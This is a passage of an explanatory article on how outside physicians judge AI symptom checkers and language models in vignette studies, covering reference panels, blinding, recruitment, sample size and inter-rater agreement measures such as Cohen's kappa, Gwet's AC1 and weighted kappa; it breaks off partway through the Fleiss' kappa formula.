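# How panels of outside physicians rate AI diagnostic advice: top-three diagnoses, urgency, referral and agreement between raters

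## What the physicians are asked to judge

Some AI systems give diagnostic advice: a person describes symptoms, and the system lists possible causes, recommends how soon to seek care and sometimes suggests what kind of specialist to see. These systems include symptom checkers, which are apps and websites that ask users about their symptoms, and large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually test them on written patient cases before trying them on patients, and rely on physicians to judge the answers. An impartial judgment requires external physicians, meaning licensed physicians who took no part in building the system and do not work for its developer.

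A vignette is a short written description of a patient, typically with age, sex, relevant medical history and symptoms. Medical schools traditionally used vignettes to test students, according to Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*. They are convenient because any number of systems and physicians can answer the same case. However, Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, point out that a physician reading a vignette cannot ask another question, examine the patient or pick up on nonverbal cues, and that clinicians who invent cases may produce textbook versions of diseases. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, add that the writers often know things a patient at home would not, such as the diagnosis or laboratory results. Some vignettes also describe problems that would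 rarely send anyone to a symptom checker, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which people easily recognise once they have had them.

Researchers still routinely use this method. Cai, Bi and colleagues gave 50 vignettes of urological emergencies to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 (*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, October 2026). Paris, Agarwal and colleagues wrote 100 hypothetical referral letters about problems of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets, and compared the urgency ratings of five models with those of experts (*Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, 2026).

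### A swollen calf after a flight

The following case is invented and does not come from any study. A 58-year-old woman has had a painful, swollen left calf for two days after a long flight. An AI system reads the description and gives the answers in the right-hand column.

| | Reference answer | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Deep vein thrombosis | 1. Muscle strain; 2. Deep vein thrombosis; 3. Cellulitis |
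| Urgency | Same day | Appointment within a week |
| Specialty | Acute medicine | Orthopaedics |

Deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot in a deep vein, most often in the leg. Part of the clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient, so the woman needs care the same day. Cellulitis is a skin infection. Acute medicine is the hospital specialty that looks after adults in the first hours and days of a sudden illness.

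The AI's three conditions form a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, ranked from most to least likely. Whether this list counts as correct depends on how far down the scorer looks. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) used the labels M1, M10 and M20 for the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis came first, among the first ten or among the first twenty. By the same pattern, M3 is the share in which it came among the first three. The calf answer counts as correct under M3 but not under M1.

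A hit of this kind doesn't depend on the rest of the list. Painter and colleagues would prefer to compare the whole list with a reference list, because every condition that a system suggests ought to fit the case. They also see a problem with vignettes about rare diseases. The symptoms of a rare disease often match those of a much more common one, so a sensible physician would put the common disease first. A scorer who looks only for the rare disease at the top would mark that physician wrong.

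Urgency advice, which most papers call triage, combines two recommendations that Painter and colleagues separate: how soon a professional should assess the patient, and in what setting, such as a pharmacy, a general practice or an emergency department. The calf case uses a four-level scale: self-care, appointment within a week, same day, and emergency. The AI's advice is one level less urgent than the reference answer, which is called undertriage. Telling the woman to call an ambulance would have been overtriage, meaning advice more urgent than the reference answer.

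The number of urgency levels can determine whether an error is detected. Kopka and Feufel recommend using three levels, emergency, non-emergency and self-care, so that studies can be compared. They suggest that a category for care within one day could count as non-emergency, and that researchers should repeat the analysis with other groupings to see whether the results hold. On the three-level scale, "same day" and "within a week" are both non-emergency, so the AI's advice to the woman with the clot is scored as correct.

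The specialist referral names the branch of medicine that should treat the patient. In the calf case, the system wrongly ranks muscle strain first and refers the patient to orthopaedics, a plausible choice for a strain but the wrong one here. The system can therefore include the correct diagnosis in its top three while its advice sends the patient to the wrong department several days late. A study that reports only the diagnosis would miss this danger. The right referral also depends on how a hospital divides its work, so *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing models against the specialties and procedures of the institution the cases come from.

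The middle column of the table holds the reference answers, which are the diagnosis, urgency level and specialty that the scorer treats as correct. Most papers call them the gold standard, but the term overstates how reliable they are. Painter and colleagues write that in practice there is no ideal way to triage a patient and no perfect differential diagnosis, but researchers need a fixed answer to calculate a score. Even for diagnosis alone, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, most conditions lack a single error-free test, so researchers often convene a panel of experts. If the woman with the swollen calf were real, an ultrasound scan could probably show whether she had a clot, but physicians would still have to judge whether she should have gone to hospital that afternoon or immediately.

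### Three jobs for physicians

Physicians can have three roles in such a test. A reference panel decides the reference answers. In the calf case, its members settle on deep vein thrombosis as the diagnosis, same day as the urgency and acute medicine as the referral. Comparison physicians answer the same cases as the AI, without seeing the reference answers, so that researchers can compare their scores with the AI's. A judging panel decides whether existing answers match the reference or how good they are. Its members might have to decide, for example, whether "blood clot in the leg" is close enough to "deep vein thrombosis".

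The usual form of the test goes back to Semigran, Linder and colleagues' *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015). They compiled 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources: 15 emergencies, 15 cases needing ordinary medical care and 15 the patient could manage at home. Two physicians independently rated the urgency of each case, then discussed their disagreements. A researcher not otherwise involved in the study entered the cases into 23 symptom checkers. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and within the first 20 suggestions in 58%. Their urgency advice was correct 57% of the time.

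Those percentages describe the software of 2015 and are now only of historical interest. The design matters more because most later studies copied it, often along with the vignettes. Schmieding and colleagues ran the same 45 cases through 22 apps in 2020 and kept the original reference answers, so they could compare the two years directly. Median accuracy on urgency fell slightly, from 59.1% to 55.8%. But any misjudgement by the original two physicians carries over into every study that reuses their answers.

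The overall score also depends on the equal split into thirds. Semigran and colleagues found correct urgency advice in 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergencies and 33% of self-care cases, and the overall 57% is close to the unweighted average of the three. Emergencies may be much rarer among real users. If 10% of cases were emergencies, 30% non-emergencies and 60% suitable for self-care, the same accuracy at each level would give an overall score of about 44%. Kopka and Feufel count this mismatch with real users among the main weaknesses of the traditional vignette sets.

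The 2015 set includes a case similar to the calf case. A 65-year-old woman, recently in hospital with pneumonia, has had pain and swelling in one leg for five days, and her right calf measures 4 cm more around than her left. The set lists her case as an emergency. She is older and has mild heart failure, so the two cases are not equivalent, but another panel could easily class the 58-year-old as an emergency too, which would make the AI's advice two levels too low instead of one.

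In 2016 members of the same research group added physicians for comparison. They posted the 45 vignettes on Human Dx, an online platform where doctors work through cases, and 234 physicians answered at least one. At least 20 physicians answered each vignette, giving the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives, according to Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine*. The participants did not know which cases on the platform belonged to the study. Because they answered in their own words, two physicians independently judged whether the correct diagnosis came first or in the top three, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Research* (2016).

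The physicians had the reference diagnosis in their top three in 84.3% of cases, against 51.2% for the symptom checkers, according to AJMC's *Physicians Outperform Online Symptom Checkers in Diagnosis Accuracy* (2016). They put it first in 72.1%, against 34%. The gap was widest in urgent cases, where the physicians were right 79.1% of the time and the checkers 24.3%. About half of the physicians were still in specialist training, but accuracy hardly differed between interns, residents and senior doctors. Physicians who solve cases on a website in their own time may be better at written cases than their colleagues, so 84.3% could somewhat overstate physicians' accuracy. Even so, these physicians missed the reference diagnosis with all three guesses in roughly one case in six, and an AI's score means little without the physicians' score on the same cases.

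### When one group does two jobs

In the 2016 comparison, one group of people answered the cases and another judged the answers. Studies often combine these jobs, partly because physicians' time is expensive, and each combination distorts the result differently.

If members of the reference panel also serve as comparison physicians, they are scored against their own answers. When any two physicians choose the same urgency level in 80% of cases, an AI that behaves exactly like a typical physician will score 80% against one physician's reference answers, while the physician who wrote them will score 100%. The AI will then appear 20 points worse than a human even though it is no worse. Researchers can estimate how large this effect might be only if several physicians first rate the cases separately. They can then calculate the agreement between those physicians, for instance with kappa, which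 corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

The bias runs the other way when the reference panel sees the AI's answers before settling its own. Research on medical tests has long had names for this. In diagnostic review bias, knowing the result of the test being evaluated influences how someone reads the reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, without indicating that anyone had read the X-rays independently of the ultrasound results. In incorporation bias, the result of the test being evaluated becomes part of the reference answer, which makes the measured accuracy too high. A panel that sees the AI's answer of "muscle strain" before considering the calf itself may well find that diagnosis more reasonable.

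*METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, warns that a panel may fail to reach the correct diagnosis if it can't see the scans being tested. This objection has little force for vignettes, because a scan contains new facts about the patient, whereas an AI's answer to a vignette contains only an opinion about facts the panel already has.

Judges can also favour an answer because of who wrote it. Physicians who wrote the comparison answers and then act as judges will recognise their own reasoning, and a judge who knows that a machine produced an answer may rate it more harshly or more kindly. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for finding bias in studies of medical language models, with separate headings for the reference answers and the evaluators. It cites a review of 137 chatbot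 studies, which found that many reports described the reference standard or the blinding of evaluators poorly or not at all.

The research group behind the 2015 vignettes had difficulty judging its own cases when it tested an early version of ChatGPT on them. For *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, the researchers decided whether ChatGPT's replies matched the urgency levels the group had set. One emergency vignette describes a four-year-old boy with bloody diarrhoea and a dangerous complication of food poisoning. ChatGPT recommended contacting his paediatrician or going to an urgent care centre or emergency room as soon as possible, and the researchers marked this as correct. A stricter judge could have objected that a call to the paediatrician is not emergency care. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians may disagree, and they printed every reply with their reasons for each score so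 that readers can check the scoring.

A language model can also fill several of these roles. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested urgency, referral and diagnosis on 2,000 emergency department records. The records did not show which specialist each patient should see, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, derive the reference specialties from the final diagnoses. The same model then answered the cases and judged whether the predicted diagnoses were right. It came first on referral, naming at least one reference specialty among its three suggestions for 88.05% of patients when given only their symptoms and personal details. Two older Claude models scored 87.70% and 87.10%.

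The narrow margin gives little sign of bias towards the model that wrote the reference answers, and that model had different information when it wrote them. But all the models came from one developer, and shared tendencies could have raised every score. Four clinicians checked a subset of the reference specialties and on average rejected only 2.63% as incorrect. One rejected none and another 9.15%, so the result of this check also depended on the clinician.

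Peven, Wickham and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, kept the tasks most separate. They tested three symptom checkers for gynaecological conditions made by Flo Health, where most of them worked, and recruited general practitioners with no previous tie to the company. Five wrote the cases and others reviewed them. The researchers then removed all notes about the writer's intended diagnosis and gave the cases to six new physicians. Three of these independently classified each case, and the majority view became the reference answer. Another five physicians, who knew neither the classification nor the condition under test, entered the cases into the software. The study used at least 16 physicians for 72 short cases, each with a yes-or-no answer about a single condition.

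## Recruiting and instructing the physicians

Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, divided the work among physicians much as Peven and colleagues did, but for 400 vignettes. They ran the cases through six symptom checkers between November 2021 and January 2022. The scores are now out of date, but any new study has to make the same choices about its physicians.

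| Group | Number | Average experience | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own physicians | 3 | – | Compile the vignettes and their reference diagnoses |
| External reviewers | 7 | 8.4 years | Accept or reject each vignette |
| External physicians entering cases | 3 | 4.2 years | Answer the apps' questions on the imaginary patient's behalf |
| Comparison physicians | 3 | 16.6 years | Diagnose the same 400 cases without reference books |

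The reviewers used a web portal that hid each other's verdicts. When a reviewer rejected a vignette and proposed changes, the developer's team revised it and submitted it for another round. A vignette entered the test once five of the seven reviewers had accepted it. The review lasted seven weeks. If every reviewer read every case, each read about eight a day, including weekends and not counting repeat rounds. At that pace, some of the reviews were probably quick.

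### Licence, specialty and experience

A protocol should name the licence it requires, because "clinician" covers many professions. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) used ratings from 100 licensed clinicians, of whom 51% were nurses, 18% psychologists, 17% general practitioners and 9% psychiatrists. That mix may suit descriptions of post-traumatic stress, but nobody could present the ratings as physicians' judgment. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared a consultation chatbot called Doctorina with eight physicians in Poland. Each physician needed a medical degree, a valid Polish licence, and current practice or training in family medicine, general practice or internal medicine. Many countries publish a register of doctors, where checking a licence takes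 a few minutes.

Painter and colleagues list 15 points that a common standard for testing symptom checkers should settle, including the role, specialty and seniority of the clinicians. Some earlier studies took their reference answers from general practitioners alone, while others also used paramedics, pharmacists, emergency consultants and triage nurses. Painter and colleagues suspect that such differences help explain the studies' conflicting results, but they don't say which mix of clinicians is right.

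One sensible rule is to choose the kind of physician the patient would see first. Peven and colleagues used general practitioners rather than gynaecologists for this reason, and because their cases included thyroid disease and urinary infections as well as gynaecological conditions. The woman with the swollen calf would see a general practitioner or an emergency physician before anyone knew she had a clot, whereas a specialist in blood clots mostly sees patients someone else has already triaged. Specialists are better judges when the question is specialised. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, six physicians rated only cases from their own fields.

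### Finding physicians and paying them

Researchers can recruit physicians by asking colleagues, approaching strangers individually or sending a mass mailing. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a mass mailing for *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for physicians. They used a commercial database of US physicians and the national registry of their specialties to invite physicians from each specialty in proportion to its share of the questions. Of the 12,000 physicians who received an email, 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The invitations were random, but the few physicians who accepted may have been unusually interested in AI, so they were not a random sample. The reported figures let readers judge this problem, whereas Nkansah and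 colleagues, who approached physicians directly, kept no record of how many they had asked or why others declined.

Raters should declare their employment, shareholdings and consultancy work, and whether they use the product under test. About half of Feng and colleagues' raters had OpenEvidence accounts. The researchers analysed users and non-users separately, and both groups preferred the tool on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness, though non-users' preference was weaker. People who write the rules can have interests too. Painter and one co-author disclosed in their paper that they had previously worked for symptom-checker companies.

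Physicians have little spare time, so most of these studies paid them. Payment should not depend on the result, and paying per case encourages physicians to rush. Feng and colleagues recorded how long each rating took and excluded those submitted in under ten seconds. Only 18 were that fast, and the median rating time was 127 seconds.

### How independent were Hammoud's physicians?

None of the external physicians in the 400-vignette study had helped develop any of the six apps, so they meet the usual definition of independence. But all the authors worked for Avey, the company whose app performed best, and the first author founded the company. The authors recruited every external physician through their own professional networks.

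Requiring five acceptances out of seven gives some protection against a reviewer who wants to please a friend, but none against a biased choice of cases. A reviewer can reject a badly written vignette but cannot easily notice when a set of well-written ones favours diseases the app handles well. Avey's own team selected the cases from examination books and medical websites, and added details that the apps were likely to ask about.

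The physicians who entered the cases in Hammoud and colleagues' study had more direct influence. They could see which app they were using, and they used their own judgment when an app asked a question the vignette did not answer. One of the three had also been a reviewer, and so had probably already seen the correct diagnoses.

The choice of comparison physicians mattered most. Avey included the reference diagnosis in its top three in 87.3% of cases, while the three physicians averaged 72.5%, with individual scores of 62%, 67.2% and 88.2%. If the authors had happened to know three physicians as good as the best one, Avey would have trailed by about one point instead of leading by 15. They acknowledge that the three may not represent primary care physicians in general.

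Hammoud and colleagues published the vignettes, the physicians' answers and screenshots of every app's output. Outsiders can therefore find scoring errors and rerun the cases, but they cannot change who was selected. Painter and colleagues want third parties to run such tests, and cite an English regulator's proposal for a national set of patient histories that developers never see. A developer could also pay a university to recruit the physicians and hold the cases, which would remove most of these doubts at modest cost.

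### Assigning cases, training and dropouts

Random assignment stops physicians from choosing the cases they find easy. Varying the order also helps, because people tire. Nkansah and colleagues made five pairs of 30-case packets, and the two packets in each pair held the same cases in different orders. Each of the eight physicians worked through one packet in a single session of about six hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case. Two packets went unused, so 60 of the 150 cases had an answer from only one physician.

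Each physician received one practice case the day before, to learn the interface. More pilot cases would also expose ambiguous instructions, for example if half the raters read "same day" as "before midnight" and the others as "within 24 hours". The researchers can then correct the wording, keep it unchanged for the main study, and discard the pilot answers. Training should not teach raters which answers the researchers prefer. Raters who have learned those preferences will agree with one another more than ordinary physicians do, and the study will overstate how clear the cases are.

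Some physicians will leave before finishing, and if they tend to stop at difficult cases, the remaining answers will look too good. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to keep partial work and how to replace the missing ratings. Feng and colleagues kept the completed comparisons from unfinished sessions. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports that two of the 29 published hospital cases selected for evaluation by five physicians never received a response.

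### What the instruction sheet should settle

The following sheet is an illustration for the calf case, written for physicians who answer the cases themselves.

| Point | Instruction to the rater | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Read only the vignette. You will not see the intended diagnosis or the AI's answer. | Raters drift towards an answer they have already seen |
| Diagnoses | List up to three, most likely first. | Long lists have more chances to be right |
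| Specificity | Be as precise as the facts allow: "deep vein thrombosis", not "circulation problem". | Scorers have to guess what the rater meant |
| Urgency | Choose one: emergency (go now), same day, within a week, or self-care. | "Soon" means different things to different people |
| Referral | Say whether she needs a specialist. If so, choose one from the list. | Hospitals use different names for departments |
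| Confidence | Give a percentage for your first diagnosis and for the urgency level. | A firm disagreement looks the same as two guesses |
| Aids | Use no books, websites or AI systems. | Some raters look things up and others don't |
| Discussion | Submit your answers before talking to other raters. | One persuasive rater counts several times |

The instruction on how many diagnoses to list has a large effect on the scores. Hammoud and colleagues asked their physicians for a main diagnosis and a differential. When the scorers counted the first five conditions instead of the first three, the physicians' average rose by only 0.4 points, while the Avey app's rose by 2.7. The physicians had probably written short lists, as doctors do when they are fairly sure. Part of the app's top-three lead may therefore come from its longer lists. Telling physicians to fill all three places if they can would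 make the comparison fairer.

Raters need an explicit rule for how specific a diagnosis should be, because a broad answer such as "infection" is almost never wrong, while an exact subtype may go beyond the evidence. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of clinic visits, gave its 108 physician raters a separate option for a diagnosis that was too broad when the facts supported a more specific one. Hammoud and colleagues instead accepted umbrella names and directly related diseases as matches.

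The ban on aids is harder to justify. Hammoud and colleagues argue that working from memory resembles a live consultation, but physicians look things up, so a closed-book test probably understates their performance in practice. It matters most that the sheet states the rule and that someone can enforce it. A physician working at home could paste a vignette into a chatbot, and the study would then be comparing one AI with another. Nkansah and colleagues put all eight physicians in one room in Warsaw with an observer who had no connection to the developer.

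Raters also need a way to say that a case cannot be answered, but they may skip hard cases if they can opt out freely. *AI Consilium* allowed the mark "non-evaluable" only for certain items.

### The people who type the cases in

A language model can read a vignette directly. A traditional symptom checker asks questions, so someone has to play the patient, and that person can change the result. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, measured by how much. They paid people without medical training £15 an hour to enter 114 vignettes into the symptom checker made by Healthily, the authors' employer. Three people worked under each of three sets of instructions:

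- The first group chose for themselves which symptoms to enter as the main complaint.
- The second group received the main complaint in plain English.
- The third group received the main complaint and also had to decline any symptom that the vignette did not mention, apart from synonyms and broader categories.

Agreement on the app's top diagnosis, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.49 in the first group, 0.66 in the second and 0.72 in the third. Agreement on urgency rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and then 0.71. The researchers used a newer version of the app for each group, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement. But when the first group's members entered the same vignettes again about six months later, they got the same top diagnosis as before only about half the time.

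Even with strict instructions, the app's accuracy in the third group was 43.9%, 50.9% or 57%, depending on who entered the vignettes. All three testers entered the vignette faithfully in only 35 of the 114 cases. Some errors came from carelessness and others from gaps in the vignettes. One vignette described a patient with several sexual partners but did not say whether the patient used protection, and all three testers answered that the sex was unprotected. The app also required testers to specify whether a cough was dry or productive when the vignette mentioned only a cough.

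Meczner and colleagues recommend that several people enter each vignette, and that someone who doesn't know the reference answer check the entries against the text wherever the results differ. They also recommend excluding or repeating the faulty consultations. After such corrections, the app's accuracy was 56.1%, up from an average of 50.6%. The corrected figure measures the software itself more accurately, but it is less representative of the results ordinary users would get, since they also misread questions. Painter and colleagues think that several people without medical training may best represent those users, whereas Hammoud and colleagues preferred physicians because physicians can give sensible answers to questions the vignette doesn't cover.

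Peven and colleagues also used physicians, but had them follow a rule instead of their own judgment when the app asked about a symptom the case didn't mention. If the case template had a field for the symptom and the writer had left it empty, the physician answered no. If the template had no such field, the physician chose "I don't know". If the app offered no neutral option, the physician answered no or, if that wasn't available either, chose the answer closest to normal. The rule can make some answers slightly wrong for the patient described, but it keeps them consistent across physicians.

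When chatbots interview the patient, physicians and AI systems may again work from different information. In the Polish study, OpenAI's o3 language model simulated the patients. Its answers drew on a fixed list of facts, but the wording could vary, and each physician or AI system received only the information that its own questions brought out.

### Hiding where an answer came from

Removing the names from answers is not enough to hide their source from the physicians who grade them. Headings, bullet points, politeness and length can all reveal that a machine wrote an answer, and abbreviations can reveal that a physician did.

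Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in an identical format and in random positions. For their main analysis they also removed the citations, because each system cites differently. They could not remove differences in length. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and came last on every measure, and all four systems won more often than they lost on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. This does not prove bias, since longer answers may be better, but hiding the source did not make the answers look alike. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, gave psychiatrists anonymous transcripts from two versions of a model. One version typically took 60 turns to interview a patient and the other took eight, so raters would have noticed the difference even without knowing which version was which.

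Some studies rewrite the answers so that the AI's and the physicians' look alike. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) put the diagnoses and plans of primary care physicians and AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, into a similar structure before three evaluators rated them. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) turned AMIE's structured answers into narratives resembling the physicians' own. However, the same nine raters had seen the structured answers in an earlier task, so they might have recognised the content. Rewriting can also remove a useful warning or tidy up a muddled answer, so a physician outside the study should compare the original and rewritten versions. A list of three diagnoses needs hardly any rewriting, which is one reason to have physicians and AI systems complete the same short form.

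Researchers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the source, as the 2025 study of published hospital cases did. Raters should guess after rating, so that the guess doesn't influence the rating. In the 2026 vignette study, clinicians thought an AI had written 15% of the texts from the full writing method and 78% of those from the simplest method, whose texts they also found much less clear. If raters take clumsy writing as a sign of AI, they may mistake a physician's badly written answer for an AI's and rate it lower out of prejudice.

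The reviewers in Nkansah and colleagues' study could see whether an answer came from Doctorina or a physician, and each answer received only one final rating. Doctorina named the reference diagnosis first in 82% of cases, and the physicians did so in 57%. Knowing the source is unlikely to explain all of this 25-point gap, since the reviewers were matching diagnoses to a reference, but it could have influenced the treatment ratings, which depended more on the reviewer's opinion.

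### How many cases and how many physicians

A system's score on a set of vignettes estimates how it would do on all similar cases. If the true score is *p* and the study has *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a true score of 70%, the margin is about 13 points with the 45 vignettes of Semigran and colleagues' 2015 set, 6 points with 200 and 4.5 points with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Adding more textbook cases narrows the margin but does not make the set more typical of real cases.

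Comparisons between two systems depend on the cases where only one of them is right. Doctorina and the general-purpose model Kimi K3 had the same result in 121 of the 150 Polish cases. In the other 29, Doctorina alone was right in 17 and Kimi alone in 12. This gives Doctorina a lead of 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4 points in Kimi's favour to 10 in Doctorina's.

Several ratings of one vignette are not independent observations, because a case that confuses one physician tends to confuse the others. Suppose three physicians each answer 100 vignettes, and their results on the same vignette have a correlation of 0.6. The 300 answers then carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or 136, independent ones. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is 7.7 points, compared with 5.2 if all 300 answers were independent. With ten physicians per vignette, the 1,000 answers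 would be equivalent to only about 156 independent ones.

Answers from the same physician also resemble one another. Feng and colleagues dealt with both problems by calculating their intervals twice, once by resampling the questions and once by resampling the physicians. The second matters whenever a study generalizes about physicians. Hammoud and colleagues' three comparison physicians put the reference diagnosis first in 49.7%, 61.3% and 72.5% of cases. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error around their 61% average would be about 28 points, despite the 400 vignettes.

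Nkansah and colleagues give an interval of 17.7 to 32.7 points for Doctorina's 25-point lead, but it reflects only the variation between cases. The lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. Researchers should therefore spend their money on recruiting more physicians if they want to claim that an AI system beats physicians, and on more cases if they want to know how accurate the system is.

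## Calculating agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement between two physicians is percent agreement (*p*ₒ), the share of cases to which they give the same answer:

*p*ₒ = cases with the same answer / all cases

Its weakness is that two raters who ignored the cases would sometimes agree too. If two physicians each approved nine AI answers in ten at random, both would approve 81% of them and both would reject 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Many other measures therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ):

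coefficient = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so perfect agreement gives 1. A negative value means the raters agreed less often than they would by chance.

### Match or no match

Cohen's kappa, for two raters, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each answer. If the first rater says yes in a share *a* of the cases and the second in a share *b*, then:

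*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With more than two possible answers, researchers multiply the two raters' shares for each answer and add up the products.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which uses the same general formula with a different estimate of chance. If π is the average share of yes answers across the raters, then *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π). With *K* possible answers, the estimate is:

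*p*ₑ = [1 / (*K* − 1)] × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

Here πₖ is the average share of ratings that fall in category *k*, and Σ means adding up over all categories.

In the following invented example, two physicians judge whether each of 100 top-three lists contains the reference diagnosis. The AI system is usually right in set A and right about half the time in set B.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say match | 85 | 43 |
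| Both say no match | 1 | 43 |
| Only the first physician says match | 7 | 7 |
| Only the second physician says match | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement according to kappa | 85.3% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.05** | **0.72** |
| Chance agreement according to AC1 | 14.7% | 50% |
| **AC1** | **0.84** | **0.72** |

In set A each physician says yes to 92 lists, so chance agreement under kappa is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.853. The observed agreement of 0.86 is barely higher, so kappa is 0.007 / 0.147, or 0.05. In set B each physician says yes to 50 lists, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and the same 86% agreement gives a kappa of 0.72. For set A, chance agreement under AC1 is only 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.147, so most of the joint yes answers count as real agreement.

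Statisticians call the result for set A the kappa paradox. It arises when one answer is much more common than the other, which is normal when physicians check the output of a good AI system. As systems improve, kappa can fall even if the physicians judge as carefully as before.

The low kappa reflects disagreement about which lists to reject. Each physician rejected eight lists in set A, but they had only one rejection in common. Their agreement on matches is 2 × 85 / (92 + 92), or 92%, and their agreement on non-matches is 2 × 1 / (8 + 8), or 12.5%. These two physicians could not reliably identify the AI's mistakes. However, both would give the system a top-three score of 92%, so the kappa of 0.05 does not cast much doubt on the overall score.

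Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using AC1 in every case. They had three evaluators judge whether researchers in 57 clinical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. All three evaluators agreed on 48 trials, and nearly all the answers were "individuals". Kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88, a fairer measure of the evaluators' agreement.

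Another result from the same evaluators weakens the recommendation. For type of trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators chose the most common design so often partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise the rarer ones. The low kappa reflected a real problem that a reader who saw only AC1 would have missed. A study of match judgments should report both coefficients and, above all, the four counts, from which readers can calculate any measure they prefer.

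### Ordered urgency levels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one physician sends the woman with the swollen calf to hospital immediately and another says the same day, that counts as much as a disagreement between an ambulance and self-care. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight *w* that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average *w* observed) / (average *w* expected by chance)

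Full agreement has a weight of 0. Linear weights equal the number of levels between the two answers (1, 2 or 3 on a four-level scale), and quadratic weights equal that number squared (1, 4 or 9). To find the average weight expected by chance, researchers pair the two raters' answers at random, keeping each rater's total for each level the same.

Suppose two physicians rate 100 cases, each uses all four levels 25 times, and they agree on 70 cases.

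| | All 30 disagreements one level apart | All 30 disagreements three levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Plain kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| **Quadratic weighted kappa** | **0.88** | **−0.08** |

Chance agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, so plain kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 in both columns. For quadratic-weighted kappa, random pairing gives an average squared distance of 2.5. The observed average in the first column is 0.30 × 1 = 0.3, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3/2.5 = 0.88. In the second column it is 0.30 × 9 = 2.7, so weighted kappa is 1 − 2.7/2.5 = −0.08. The second result is slightly worse than random pairing because in 30 cases out of 100 one physician rates the case an emergency and the other recommends self-care, whereas random pairing would produce many smaller disagreements.

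Choosing the weights involves a judgment about harm, so researchers should do it before they see the ratings. Both standard sets of weights treat the gap between "emergency" and "same day" as equal to the gap between "within a week" and "self-care", although the first gap may matter far more to a patient with a blood clot.

The number of levels also affects the result. Suppose the 30 small disagreements in the first column are spread evenly over the three boundaries between levels. Merging "same day" and "within a week" into a single non-emergency level, as Kopka and Feufel's three-level scale does, removes ten of them. With the same answers from both physicians, agreement rises to 80% and plain kappa to 0.68.

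### Specialties and larger panels

Specialties have no natural order, so plain kappa suits them. When raters choose among many specialties and use them about equally often, chance agreement is low and kappa is close to percent agreement. With ten equally common specialties, 86% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a balanced yes-or-no question. Partly for this reason, a higher kappa for referral than for diagnosis does not show that physicians agreed more on referral.

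Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to larger panels. Suppose *n* physicians rate each case, and *n*ₖ of them choose category *k*. The agreement on that case is the share of all pairs of physicians who gave the same answer:

agreement on one case = Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

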